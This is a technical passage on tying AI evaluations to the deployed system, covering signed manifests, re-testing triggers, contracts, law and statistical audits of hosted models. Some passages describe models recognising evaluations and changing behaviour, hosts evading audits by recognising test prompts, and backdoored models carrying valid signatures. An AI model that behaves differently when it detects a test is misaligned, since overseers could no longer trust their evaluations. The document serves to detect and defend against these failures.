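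*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports a similar result for seven developers and six hosts. None of these 13 providers published all three things needed to connect an evaluation to the system in service: a versioned record of what the developer tested, an identifier for what the API is serving, and a statement of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation. The researchers also ran four small experiments and found that behaviour varied with the host, the language of the request and the date, but they couldn't attribute the differences to particular causes.

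Both studies measure disclosure, so a provider with poor documents may have excellent internal records and may have changed nothing. A provider with a detailed changelog could still omit a change to its filters or routing, and neither study could detect the omission from documents. One person assigned the scores in Abraham and Bucknall's study, though a co-author checked the evidence. Some practices of Meta, which scored lowest, were harder to verify because it restricted access to its API during part of the study.

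### An identical system that recognises a test

Even if every component matches, an agent may behave differently in use than it did in testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, acknowledges that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which can distort the results. In the accounts-payable test, invented supplier names, round amounts and a purchase-order database with only ten entries could all show the agent that it is being tested.

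The paper's approach is to simulate deployment as realistically as possible. The vendor can build its test emails from old invoices, with their original errors and odd formatting, and run them against a full copy of the order database. The vendor can't be certain the model will treat the copy as real, so it should also compare how often the agent pays, holds and refuses invoices in the test with how often it does so for similar invoices in service.

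## Recording the tested version and agreeing what may change

The vendor can work out in October what has changed since March only if somebody wrote down in March what the testers ran. That record is the manifest, a signed list of the system's components with a version and, where possible, a hash for each. The vendor should write it before the tests begin, because a list written from memory a month later describes what the team believes it tested, which may differ from what it actually tested.

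### A manifest for the accounts-payable agent

The values below are invented. The last column shows what each entry rests on.

| Component | Entry in March | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 11 February 2026, by its full dated name | Provider's word |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Host's word |
| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | The one supplied with the snapshot | Provider's word |
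| System prompt | Hash 9f2c… | File the vendor holds |
| Tool definitions | Hash 41be…, covering names, descriptions and argument formats | File the vendor holds |
| Filters | Vendor's input classifier, hash 77a0…, threshold 0.8; provider's filters unknown | File for the first, nothing for the second |
| Routing rule | One API address, no fallback model; provider's internal routing unknown | Vendor's settings |
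| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 (least random), high reasoning effort | Vendor's request logs |
| Harness | Version 3.2, hash c3d8… of the full software image with all its packages | File the vendor holds |
| Permissions | One mailbox and the order database, both read-only; 5,000 euros per invoice, 20,000 per day | Settings exported from each service |
| Test report | Hash e615… | File the testers signed |

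If the vendor ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could put hashes of the weights and tokenizer in the first and third rows. With a closed model, it can record only names. An entry of "unknown" is still useful because it shows an auditor which parts of the system nobody has identified exactly.

The settings in the sampling row give only limited assurance. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a temperature of 0 or a fixed random seed can reduce variation within one snapshot, but neither guarantees that the snapshot stays in service.

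The order database and the supplier register affect the agent, but they change every day, so their hashes in the table would never match. For these, the manifest should instead list who can edit them. If the agent has a memory file, the testers should save a copy of it as it stood when the tests began.

The test report causes a small practical problem. The report has to identify the system it covers, and the manifest has to identify the report, but neither file can contain the other's hash before the other exists. Working in this order avoids the circle:

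1. The vendor freezes the components, fills in every row except the last and computes a hash of that list.
2. The testers build the agent from the listed files and settings, not from a developer's working copy, and test it.
3. The testers sign a statement that contains the hash of the list and the hash of their report.
4. The vendor adds the report to the last row and signs the complete manifest.
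5. The buyer keeps a copy, so that the vendor can't quietly rewrite the March version in October.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size, from a one-page system prompt to a 130-gigabyte model, into a 64-character hash. Changing "5,000" to "50,000" in the prompt produces a completely different hash, but so does deleting a blank line. A mismatch therefore shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters.

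A hash also doesn't identify who wrote the list. Someone who can replace a file on a server can often replace the list of hashes beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, for recording a model's files and checking them later. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes. It puts the signature in a separate file, so the model is unchanged. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

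The publisher can sign the model with its company's existing keys or through Sigstore, a free public service that removes the need to look after a long-lived key. A Sigstore signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity. Whoever verifies the model has to specify which identity they expect. Otherwise, a fraudster could sign a tampered model under their own identity, and it would pass the check.

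The testers' statement in step 3 can use in-toto, a format for signed claims about software. An in-toto statement pairs a file's hash with a claim about that file. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a signed model already contains one, wrapped in a signed envelope and then in a Sigstore bundle. Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, also accepts in-toto statements about other things, so the testers wouldn't need to build a new tool. Because their statement contains the build's hash and not a version number, nobody can pass off the March report as a test of a later build.

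### Checking the manifest at deployment

A signature is useful only if somebody verifies it, and the natural time to do that is just before the software starts. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how this works in its model catalogue, where all of NVIDIA's own models have been signed since March 2025. NVIDIA signs each version immediately before publishing it, and the customer checks the download against NVIDIA's public certificate before deploying it.

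*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes making the check compulsory through a "promotion gate", a program that every component must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate verifies signatures and claims, scans for malicious code, and allows, quarantines or blocks the component. In the paper's example, a team downloads a third-party model that has no signing identity and is in a file format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so that a person can ask for a signature or a safer format. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan but no results yet, so it is unknown how many harmless components the gate would quarantine or block.

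Tan and colleagues also list claims that a release should carry. Two of them would improve the manifest above: whether a component contains custom code, and what network and file access it needs. The sandbox can then limit the component to that access.

The gate should compare the files with the manifest every time the accounts-payable agent starts, since somebody could alter them after installation. If any tools come from an MCP server run by another company, the harness should also hash the tool descriptions at the beginning of each run and stop if they differ from the tested ones.

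This would have kept out the backdoored LiteLLM releases described earlier. They came from the project's real publishing account, so they might have passed a check on the publisher's identity, but their hashes could not have matched the version the vendor tested. Pinning gives no protection if the tested version was already malicious. Tan and colleagues make the same point about backdoored models, which behave normally until a rare input triggers them and can still carry a valid signature.

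The larger gap is that the gate checks files only on the machine where it runs. A hosting company could verify a signed model, store it safely and answer customers' requests with a cheaper one. The signature would still be valid, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. Hardware attestation tries to provide evidence of which file a remote server has loaded.

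### When the model is closed

The vendor of the accounts-payable agent has no model file to hash, but it can put the full snapshot name in its settings and log the model name and any system fingerprint that the API returns with each answer. The vendor has a reason to investigate if either logged value changes. Unchanged values are only weak evidence that the system is the same, because the provider sets both.

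Replicate's content hashes, mentioned in the first section, are the best alternative that Abraham and Bucknall found. An ordinary snapshot name is only a label that the provider promises not to move, whereas a changed deployment on Replicate should get a new identifier. An honest provider therefore can't move a name to a new version without customers noticing, which is probably a more common problem than dishonesty. But customers see only the hash and the answers, not the server's memory, so they still have to trust Replicate to run what the hash identifies. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go somewhat too far in concluding that an evaluator who recorded the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-identical.

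When the provider retires a pinned model snapshot, the vendor has to move to another model, even if it hasn't finished testing the replacement. The vendor should therefore record the retirement date beside the snapshot name and begin testing a successor well before then.

### Which changes need a new test

Without any re-testing, the March report would be worthless within weeks, but re-testing everything after every change would be so slow that the vendor would start putting off security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to have a partial test and a full test. The partial test reruns the ordinary invoices and the stored March attacks. The full test also has testers who know what has changed try new attacks, covering every goal and entry route.

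| Change | Notice to the buyer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New orders or suppliers in the company's own records | None | None |
| Lower payment limit, narrower credential | Same week | None |
| Urgent security fix in a package | Within two working days | Partial, afterwards if necessary |
| Wording of the system prompt or a tool description | 30 days before | Partial |
| Filter threshold, sampling settings, reasoning effort | 30 days before | Partial |
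| New snapshot, different precision, different host | 30 days before | Full |
| New tool, wider credential, higher payment limit, new source of outside text | 30 days before | Full |

The last two rows require new attacks because stored attacks are least informative about a new model, and a new tool lets an attacker pursue goals that nobody tested in March. If a partial test goes badly, a full test should follow.

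"Badly" needs a number that allows for chance. Suppose the agent handles 97% of ordinary invoices correctly and the test set has 1,000 of them. If a one-point fall triggered a full re-test, an unchanged agent could trigger one about one time in ten. A two-point threshold would be crossed by chance much less often, but it would miss small declines. The vendor and the buyer should agree on the figure before they see any results.

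Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scheme for model providers, to replace vague legal terms such as "material change". Their scheme has three kinds of trigger:

- A capability trigger applies when scores on a benchmark suite shift beyond a threshold, when the model's refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or when a new dangerous capability appears. The provider then has to repeat the full evaluation.
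- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold, for example because it follows a required output format less often. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider modifies a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, tokenizer or computing budget. The provider then has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

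They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and admit that somebody still has to decide which behaviours matter. They also raise the main objection, that a provider could tune its model to stay steady on the trigger tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders a private set of tests, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

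The objection is much weaker against component triggers, because a provider that edits a filter has to report it whatever the test scores are. But these triggers depend on the provider being honest about changes that outsiders can't see. They also have to come first in practice, because a provider that doesn't run tests in response to a filter edit won't discover that the edit changed its benchmark scores.

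Some component changes to an agent that spends money require more than disclosure. For example, adding a tool that edits suppliers' bank details leaves the agent's benchmark scores unchanged but gives attackers a new way to steal every later payment. The table therefore specifies a full re-test for such changes.

### Terms to put in the contract

Where the buyer can't verify something, it needs a promise from the vendor and a remedy if the vendor breaks that promise. The terms below, between the manufacturing company and the vendor, are a plain-language starting point for a lawyer, and the time periods are only examples.

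1. Pinning. The vendor runs the agent only as the current signed manifest describes it. It calls the model by its dated snapshot name, never by an alias, and doesn't switch to another model when the first is unavailable.
2. Notice. The vendor announces changes as set out in the table of changes, and passes on any notice from the model's provider within two working days.
3. Re-testing. No change that needs a full re-test goes live until the buyer has the new report and manifest.
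4. Audit access. An auditor whom the buyer appoints may read the manifests, deployment logs, change records and test transcripts, and may run tests on a copy of the live system. The audit report lists anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.
5. Benchmarking. The buyer and its auditor may test the agent's accuracy, its security and the identity of its model, and may publish the results after giving the vendor 14 days to respond. The vendor obtains any permission it needs from the model's provider.
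6. Rollback. The vendor keeps the last accepted version ready for 90 days and returns to it within four hours of a request. If it can't, every payment waits for a clerk.

The vendor can keep these promises only if its own suppliers cooperate, and a small software company probably can't rewrite a large model provider's standard terms. In that case, the contract should say what the vendor can't control, for example that the provider may change its filters without telling the vendor. The buyer can then plan for that possibility instead of relying on a promise the vendor can't keep.

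Benchmarking needs explicit permission because six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict it or could be read that way. The six are Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. The clauses of the last five target competing uses, and a customer checking its own invoice agent is not building a rival model. The hosting company Together AI explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

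There is some precedent for this risk. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. That was a dispute between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence about how a provider would treat a customer. But a vendor whose product depends on one API has a lot to lose if it misjudges how the provider will respond.

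Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude the manufacturing company, which would be testing to protect its own money, so a contract term would still be useful even with a safe harbour.

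### What the law requires

Of three recent laws on changes and audits, only the EU's AI Act has relevant duties in force before the end of December 2026.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system that its provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. Its technical documentation must include the system's version, the changes planned in advance, and signed and dated test reports. These records come fairly close to a manifest with agreed changes.

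These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act so that high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Paying a company's suppliers isn't a listed use, so the accounts-payable agent would probably stay outside these rules even then. New prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, but they don't concern version records.

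The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that date. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and test them against attacks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, including the large American developers.

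But Abraham and Bucknall argue that the rules leave unclear which changes after release require disclosure or re-evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines give a computing-power threshold for substantial modification. This mainly suits further training, because swapping a system prompt or loosening a filter uses almost no computing power.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the audits begin a year later.

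The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. In effect, each large developer writes its own test for substantial modification, and the auditor checks whether the developer complied with it.

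The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These could include records of what the developer deployed, which an auditor could use to compare the evaluated version with the one in service, but the Act's sections on reports, audits and incidents don't require this comparison. The audit covers how the developer handles catastrophic risk, not whether a customer's invoice agent behaves as it did in March. The accounts-payable vendor doesn't train a frontier model, so it has no duties under these sections.

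California's AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026. The statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) provides for a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work and must keep their evidence for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, and it wouldn't cover an audit that a buyer orders purely under a contract.

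None of the three laws requires a provider to prove that the version answering requests is the one it evaluated. The most useful provision for a buyer may be California's requirement that audit reports disclose any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to the auditor. For a closed hosted model, the auditor would have to disclose whether they saw anything beyond the provider's word about which snapshot was running.

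## Checking a hosted model from its answers alone

Suppose the accounts-payable vendor moves its agent to an open-weight model run by a hosting company, which promises to use the original weights at 16-bit precision. The vendor can send prompts and read the answers, but it can't inspect the server.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models such questions. The answers identified at most the model's family and developer, and answers about its size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A host can also add a line to the system prompt that makes the model identify itself as a different one.

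Comparing outputs word for word at temperature 0 also fails. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various hosts and to their own copies of two small models, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in GPU arithmetic and serving software. Auditors therefore collect many answers from both the host and a reference copy, and test whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

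### The hypotheses and the reference

For a given prompt, let P be the probability distribution over the claimed model's answers and Q the distribution over the host's answers. The test decides between two hypotheses:

- The null hypothesis is that Q = P for the prompts in the test.
- The alternative is that Q differs from P for at least some of them.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5% will accuse an honest host in about 5% of audits. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference, which depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers the auditor collects.

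The auditor also needs sample answers from P. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can download the weights, check the publisher's signature and run them on a rented machine. If a reseller hosts a closed model, the auditor can get the samples from the developer's own API. The auditor can also use answers the audited API gave a few months earlier, but then the test shows only whether the service has changed.

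In tests of this kind, both sides pick their words at random. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, contrasts these tests with checks in which both sides use the same random seed. The next section covers those checks.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between P and Q with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference, and z and z′ are two from the host, then

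MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over all possible answers. If both sides run the same model, an answer from the host resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is zero. The test compares only answers to the same prompt and then averages over the prompts.

Their preferred kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. The related Hamming distance counts the positions that differ.

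For a toy calculation, suppose a prompt asks for a three-word instruction about an invoice, and the auditor collects four answers from each side:

| Reference | Host |
|---|---|
| pay invoice now | hold it today |
| pay invoice today | hold it now |
| pay invoice now | hold it today |
| pay it now | hold invoice today |

1. Compare every pair of reference answers. The six pairs have 2, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2 matching words, an average of 2.
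2. Do the same for the host's answers. The average is again 2.
3. Compare each reference answer with each of the host's answers. The 16 pairs have 12 matching words in total, an average of 0.75.
4. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 2.5.

A permutation test shows whether 2.5 is unusually large. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "host" are arbitrary, so the auditor can pool all eight answers, divide them into two new groups of four and calculate the MMD again. Grouping them by their middle word, for example, gives about 1.92. There are 70 ways to divide the answers, and only the actual division and the same one with the labels swapped reach 2.5. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Real audits have far too many divisions to list, so the software tries several hundred random ones.

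The word-matching kernel adds up matches position by position, so the test compares only how often each word appears in each position, not which words appear together. Suppose one model answers "pay today" and "hold tomorrow" equally often, while another answers "pay tomorrow" and "hold today" equally often. The models never give the same answer, yet the MMD between them is zero. A kernel that scores only identical answers would tell them apart, but it works badly on long answers, which rarely repeat exactly. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the word-matching kernel needs fewer samples in practice.

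In simulations, each audit used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked copies was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, a difference few customers would care about. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

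Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit precision as honest, so they compared each endpoint with a reference at each precision and flagged it only if it failed against both. This limits false alarms, because an honest host matches one of the two references and rarely fails against it.

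A flag doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied, which a changed sampling setting could explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider in the audit received the results before publication.

### Ranks, fingerprints, tool choices and log-probabilities

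Ten answers to the same prompt are an unusual pattern that a host might notice. The rank-based uniformity test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer from the host for each prompt:

1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the host and 100 from a local copy of the claimed model.
2. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, using the average logarithm of their positions.
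3. Calculate r, the share of local answers that score below the host's answer, and break ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the local answers. Many values of r near 1 would mean that the host's answers contain too many tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability.

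Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over every share of replaced traffic from 0 to 100%. A test that flagged 5% of hosts at random would score 0.05. The rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05, 0.13 and 0.05 against 8-bit copies, which is little or no better than chance.

The rank test was less sensitive than the MMD test to a trivial formatting difference. One host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged that host in every trial, but in only about 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space. The rank test flagged it in about 19% of trials without that correction.

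Fingerprinting instead identifies which known model the answers most resemble. LLMmap sends a few specially written queries and uses a pretrained classifier to match the responses to a model. This can expose a small model offered under a famous model's name, but it is poorly suited to detecting altered copies. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertClaim* that a model derived from the claimed one will usually resemble it more than any other known model. Zhu and colleagues note that designers make fingerprints stable under fine-tuning, which an auditor wants to detect.

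An agent's tool choices can serve as a fingerprint of its model. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job and records how often it picks each. The kernel is 1 if two samples have the same prompt template and the same choice, and 0 otherwise, so the estimated MMD is the squared distance between the two models' choice frequencies. If the reference model picks "look_up_order" over an equivalent tool 80% of the time and the host's model picks it 50% of the time, the squared distance for that template is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

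Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) mentions log-probability tracking among earlier methods. An auditor follows the average log-probability of a single token, and a shift suggests that the weights or the serving software have changed. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, but they found small differences in them even when the same model ran on different chips or software versions. Many providers don't supply log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

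### Quantized copies, mixed traffic and recognised tests

Cai and colleagues examined three ways a host could save money without being caught: using a quantized copy of the model, substituting another model for only part of the traffic, and serving the real model whenever it recognises an audit.

Text classifiers trained on 10,000 examples per version could not distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit copies. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% when distinguishing entirely different models. Quantization evidently leaves the style of the text nearly unchanged, so a classifier that recognises style cannot detect it.

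They tested the MMD method on 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose host replaced some answers with those of an 8-bit copy. With 20% of answers replaced, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when the quantized copy gave every answer. That rate is much lower than the median that Gao and colleagues reported, although their median also covered 4-bit and watermarked copies, which are easier to detect.

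Cai and colleagues argued that a host could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model, but they didn't measure how well this works. Lu and colleagues later simulated this evasion. Their full method detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in every audit when the host answered all requests with the copy. When the host recognised half of one set of test prompts and answered those with the real model, detection fell to 15%.

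They also tested how easily a host could recognise audit sessions. Given ten leaked audits built from invented coding tasks, a simple text classifier identified at least 99.6% of further audits while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary sessions. When the audit tasks came from the same real software projects as other customers' requests, it identified at most 1.1%. The accounts-payable vendor can therefore best disguise audits by using a large supply of real invoices with new numbers and dates.

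### Honest hosts that change a permitted setting

All of these tests can also flag a host that has done nothing wrong. For example, the company behind a coding agent may switch off extended reasoning or add a system prompt without changing the model. This changes the distribution of answers, so a test of Q = P correctly rejects the null hypothesis, but the auditor would be mistaken to conclude that the host had substituted the model.

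Lu and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its developer's documentation or common practice permits. The MMD test, the rank test and the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin flagged the host in every audit with reasoning switched off. Comparing the researchers' own evidence with a single reference configuration wrongly flagged the host in 68.6% of honest audits. Comparing the same evidence with all nine permitted configurations reduced that rate to 1.4%. Across seven other models, the rate was 5.6–86.8% with a single reference configuration and 0–7.1% with all permitted configurations.

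Collecting more data makes this problem worse. With a single reference, the average false-alarm rate on the open-weight models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

Tolerating small differences does not solve the problem, because honest changes can be larger than dishonest ones. On the study's scale, three of the permitted configurations had median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 from the default, while three altered copies of the model, including the 4-bit one, were 1.7 to 3.1 away. A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest configuration caught about a quarter of all substitutes and none of those three copies.

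CertClaim therefore makes the permitted configurations part of the claim:

1. The auditor lists them, including the reasoning mode, sampling settings, system prompt and precision.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model on coding tasks in every listed configuration and records several kinds of evidence, such as the order of the agent's steps, the number of tool calls and the answers to separate test prompts.
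3. The auditor gives the service similar tasks and uses permutation tests to compare the results with each configuration.
4. The auditor rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out every configuration.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from the same reasoning as in Gao and colleagues' audit with two precisions. An honest host uses one of the listed configurations, and the test for that configuration wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. A host is accused only if every test rejects, so an honest host is accused at most 5% of the time.

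CertClaim also combines the evidence for each configuration before it compares configurations. Suppose an audit of a substitute model gives these p-values:

| Evidence | Claimed model, reasoning on | Claimed model, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the agent's steps | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Answers to separate prompts | 0.002 | 0.30 |

No single permitted configuration fits both the steps and the answers. One fits the steps and another fits the answers, so an auditor who checked each kind of evidence separately would let the host pass. CertClaim takes the smallest p-value in each column and doubles it to allow for two chances of a false alarm, which gives 0.004 and 0.002. Both are below 0.05, so the claim fails.

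Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 combinations of model, harness and task set. Given one randomly chosen audit of an honest model and one of a substitute, CertClaim ranked the substitute as more suspicious 99.2% of the time on average, while none of the six earlier methods exceeded 77%. When a quarter of the traffic went to a substitute, CertClaim detected this from one batch of tasks in 70.8% to 100% of audits, depending on the model. It was weakest against substitutes that blended the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

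Lu and colleagues count a method as valid if its measured false-alarm rate is statistically compatible with 5%, so a method measured at 7.1% still passes. They reached the five closed models through a commercial gateway, so those results depend on the gateway having supplied the named models. They re-implemented *AgentProv* from its paper, so its 20% false-alarm rate on default configurations may be partly due to their version. All the tasks were coding tasks, so the accounts-payable vendor would have to build and calibrate its own tasks.

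The result also depends on which configurations are on the list. If the list leaves out a system prompt that the host adds for all customers, an honest host may fail the test. If it includes 4-bit copies because some hosts use them, a host that serves a 4-bit copy counts as honest. The vendor should therefore agree on the list with the host and put it in the manifest before anyone runs a test. The guarantee also assumes that the host keeps one configuration throughout the audit, so it doesn't cover a host that adjusts reasoning effort at busy hours.

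### Finding a small share of substituted answers

A host that diverts only one request in ten to a cheaper model saves less money but is much harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that partial substitution makes a few answers stand out and leaves most unchanged, whereas an honest change, such as a new temperature or system prompt, shifts all the answers together.

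Their method runs the claimed model's weights over each returned answer and calculates

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. The software finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes most of any shift that the answers share. It then counts the answers whose score is still above 3. To set the limit, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model in 16 to 19 permitted configurations and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles. In one set of tests, this meant flagging a host if more than 7 of 200 answers stood out.

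With 200 requests and 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the other model. Mei and colleagues mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed model in 16 settings. The power to detect the substitution was at least 69% in 13 settings and 42%, 33% and zero in the other three, with a median of 99% over all 16. In those three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, whose answers were evidently also probable under the claimed model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

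The highest false-alarm rate among 26 presumably honest endpoints was 6.9%. They are only presumed honest because the researchers classified them by their documentation and a short check of their settings, and couldn't inspect the weights. If the list of configurations had left out settings that penalise repetition, the method would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of one type. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt.

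API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so it can't test a closed model. IRIS (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) can, because it needs only text. The auditor asks for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and trains a classifier on answers from the reference model and from likely substitutes. An answer that looks untypical of the reference model counts as a "tell". A small trial beforehand determines how many requests the audit needs.

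The share of tells also gives an estimate of how much traffic the host diverts:

diverted share = (f − a) / (q − a)

where f is the share of tells among the service's answers, a the share for the reference and q the share for the substitute. If these are 20%, 2% and 62%, the host is diverting about 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

At that level of diversion, IRIS had an average power of 85% with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and it estimated the diverted share to within 4 percentage points when the substitute was in its library. The power figure covers only pairs of models that the random-number prompts separate well. A host could also learn to recognise the prompts, because few customers would send requests for random digits to a model that processes invoices.

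IRIS flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute these to quantization and differences in low-level software. Two hosts can be easy to tell apart even when both run the model they name, so a detected difference alone is weak evidence of fraud.

### The cost of repeating an audit

An auditor who tests an honest provider at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of clearing it each time. Over 20 independent audits, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A buyer who tests every month would complete 20 audits in less than two years.

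Lowering the false-alarm rate for each audit to 0.25% keeps the total at about 5%, but the audits then miss more substitutions. The auditor could instead repeat any failed audit with new data and accuse the host only if the second audit also fails. Repeating the audit reduces chance false alarms by the same amount, but an audit that would catch 70% of substitutions then catches only 49%. It doesn't prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a missing space or an unlisted system prompt, because the second audit will fail for the same reason.

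False alarms also matter when auditors compare many hosts. If 5 of 100 hosts substitute the model and the test has 77% power, it would flag about 4 of them. It would also flag about 5 of the 95 honest hosts, so more than half of the flagged hosts would be honest.

### An audit protocol

The accounts-payable vendor could audit its host in this order. If the buyer or its auditor runs the test, they need the vendor's API access and the benchmarking permission discussed in the previous section.

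1. Write down the claim, with the exact model, precision and permitted configurations, and ask the host to confirm it.
2. Obtain the reference. For an open-weight model, verify the signed weights and run them in every permitted configuration.
3. Write several hundred prompts based on real invoices, with confidential details replaced. Use new ones for each audit.
4. Choose the test, the sample size, the false-alarm rate and the rule for repeating a failed audit before collecting any answers from the host.
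5. Rehearse on known models. Count how often the test accuses the genuine model, and how often it catches a 4-bit copy, a smaller model and a 10% mixture.
6. Send the prompts through the vendor's normal account, mixed with ordinary traffic over at least a week. A short test could miss substitution at busy hours, and sticky routing could hide a bad server.
7. Keep the raw answers, times and returned model names. If the host fails, look for formatting differences first, then repeat the audit and ask the host for an explanation.
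8. Report every audit, including those that passed, with the power from the rehearsal.

The rehearsal matters most when a host passes. If the test catches a 10% mixture only a third of the time, two out of three hosts serving that mixture will pass.

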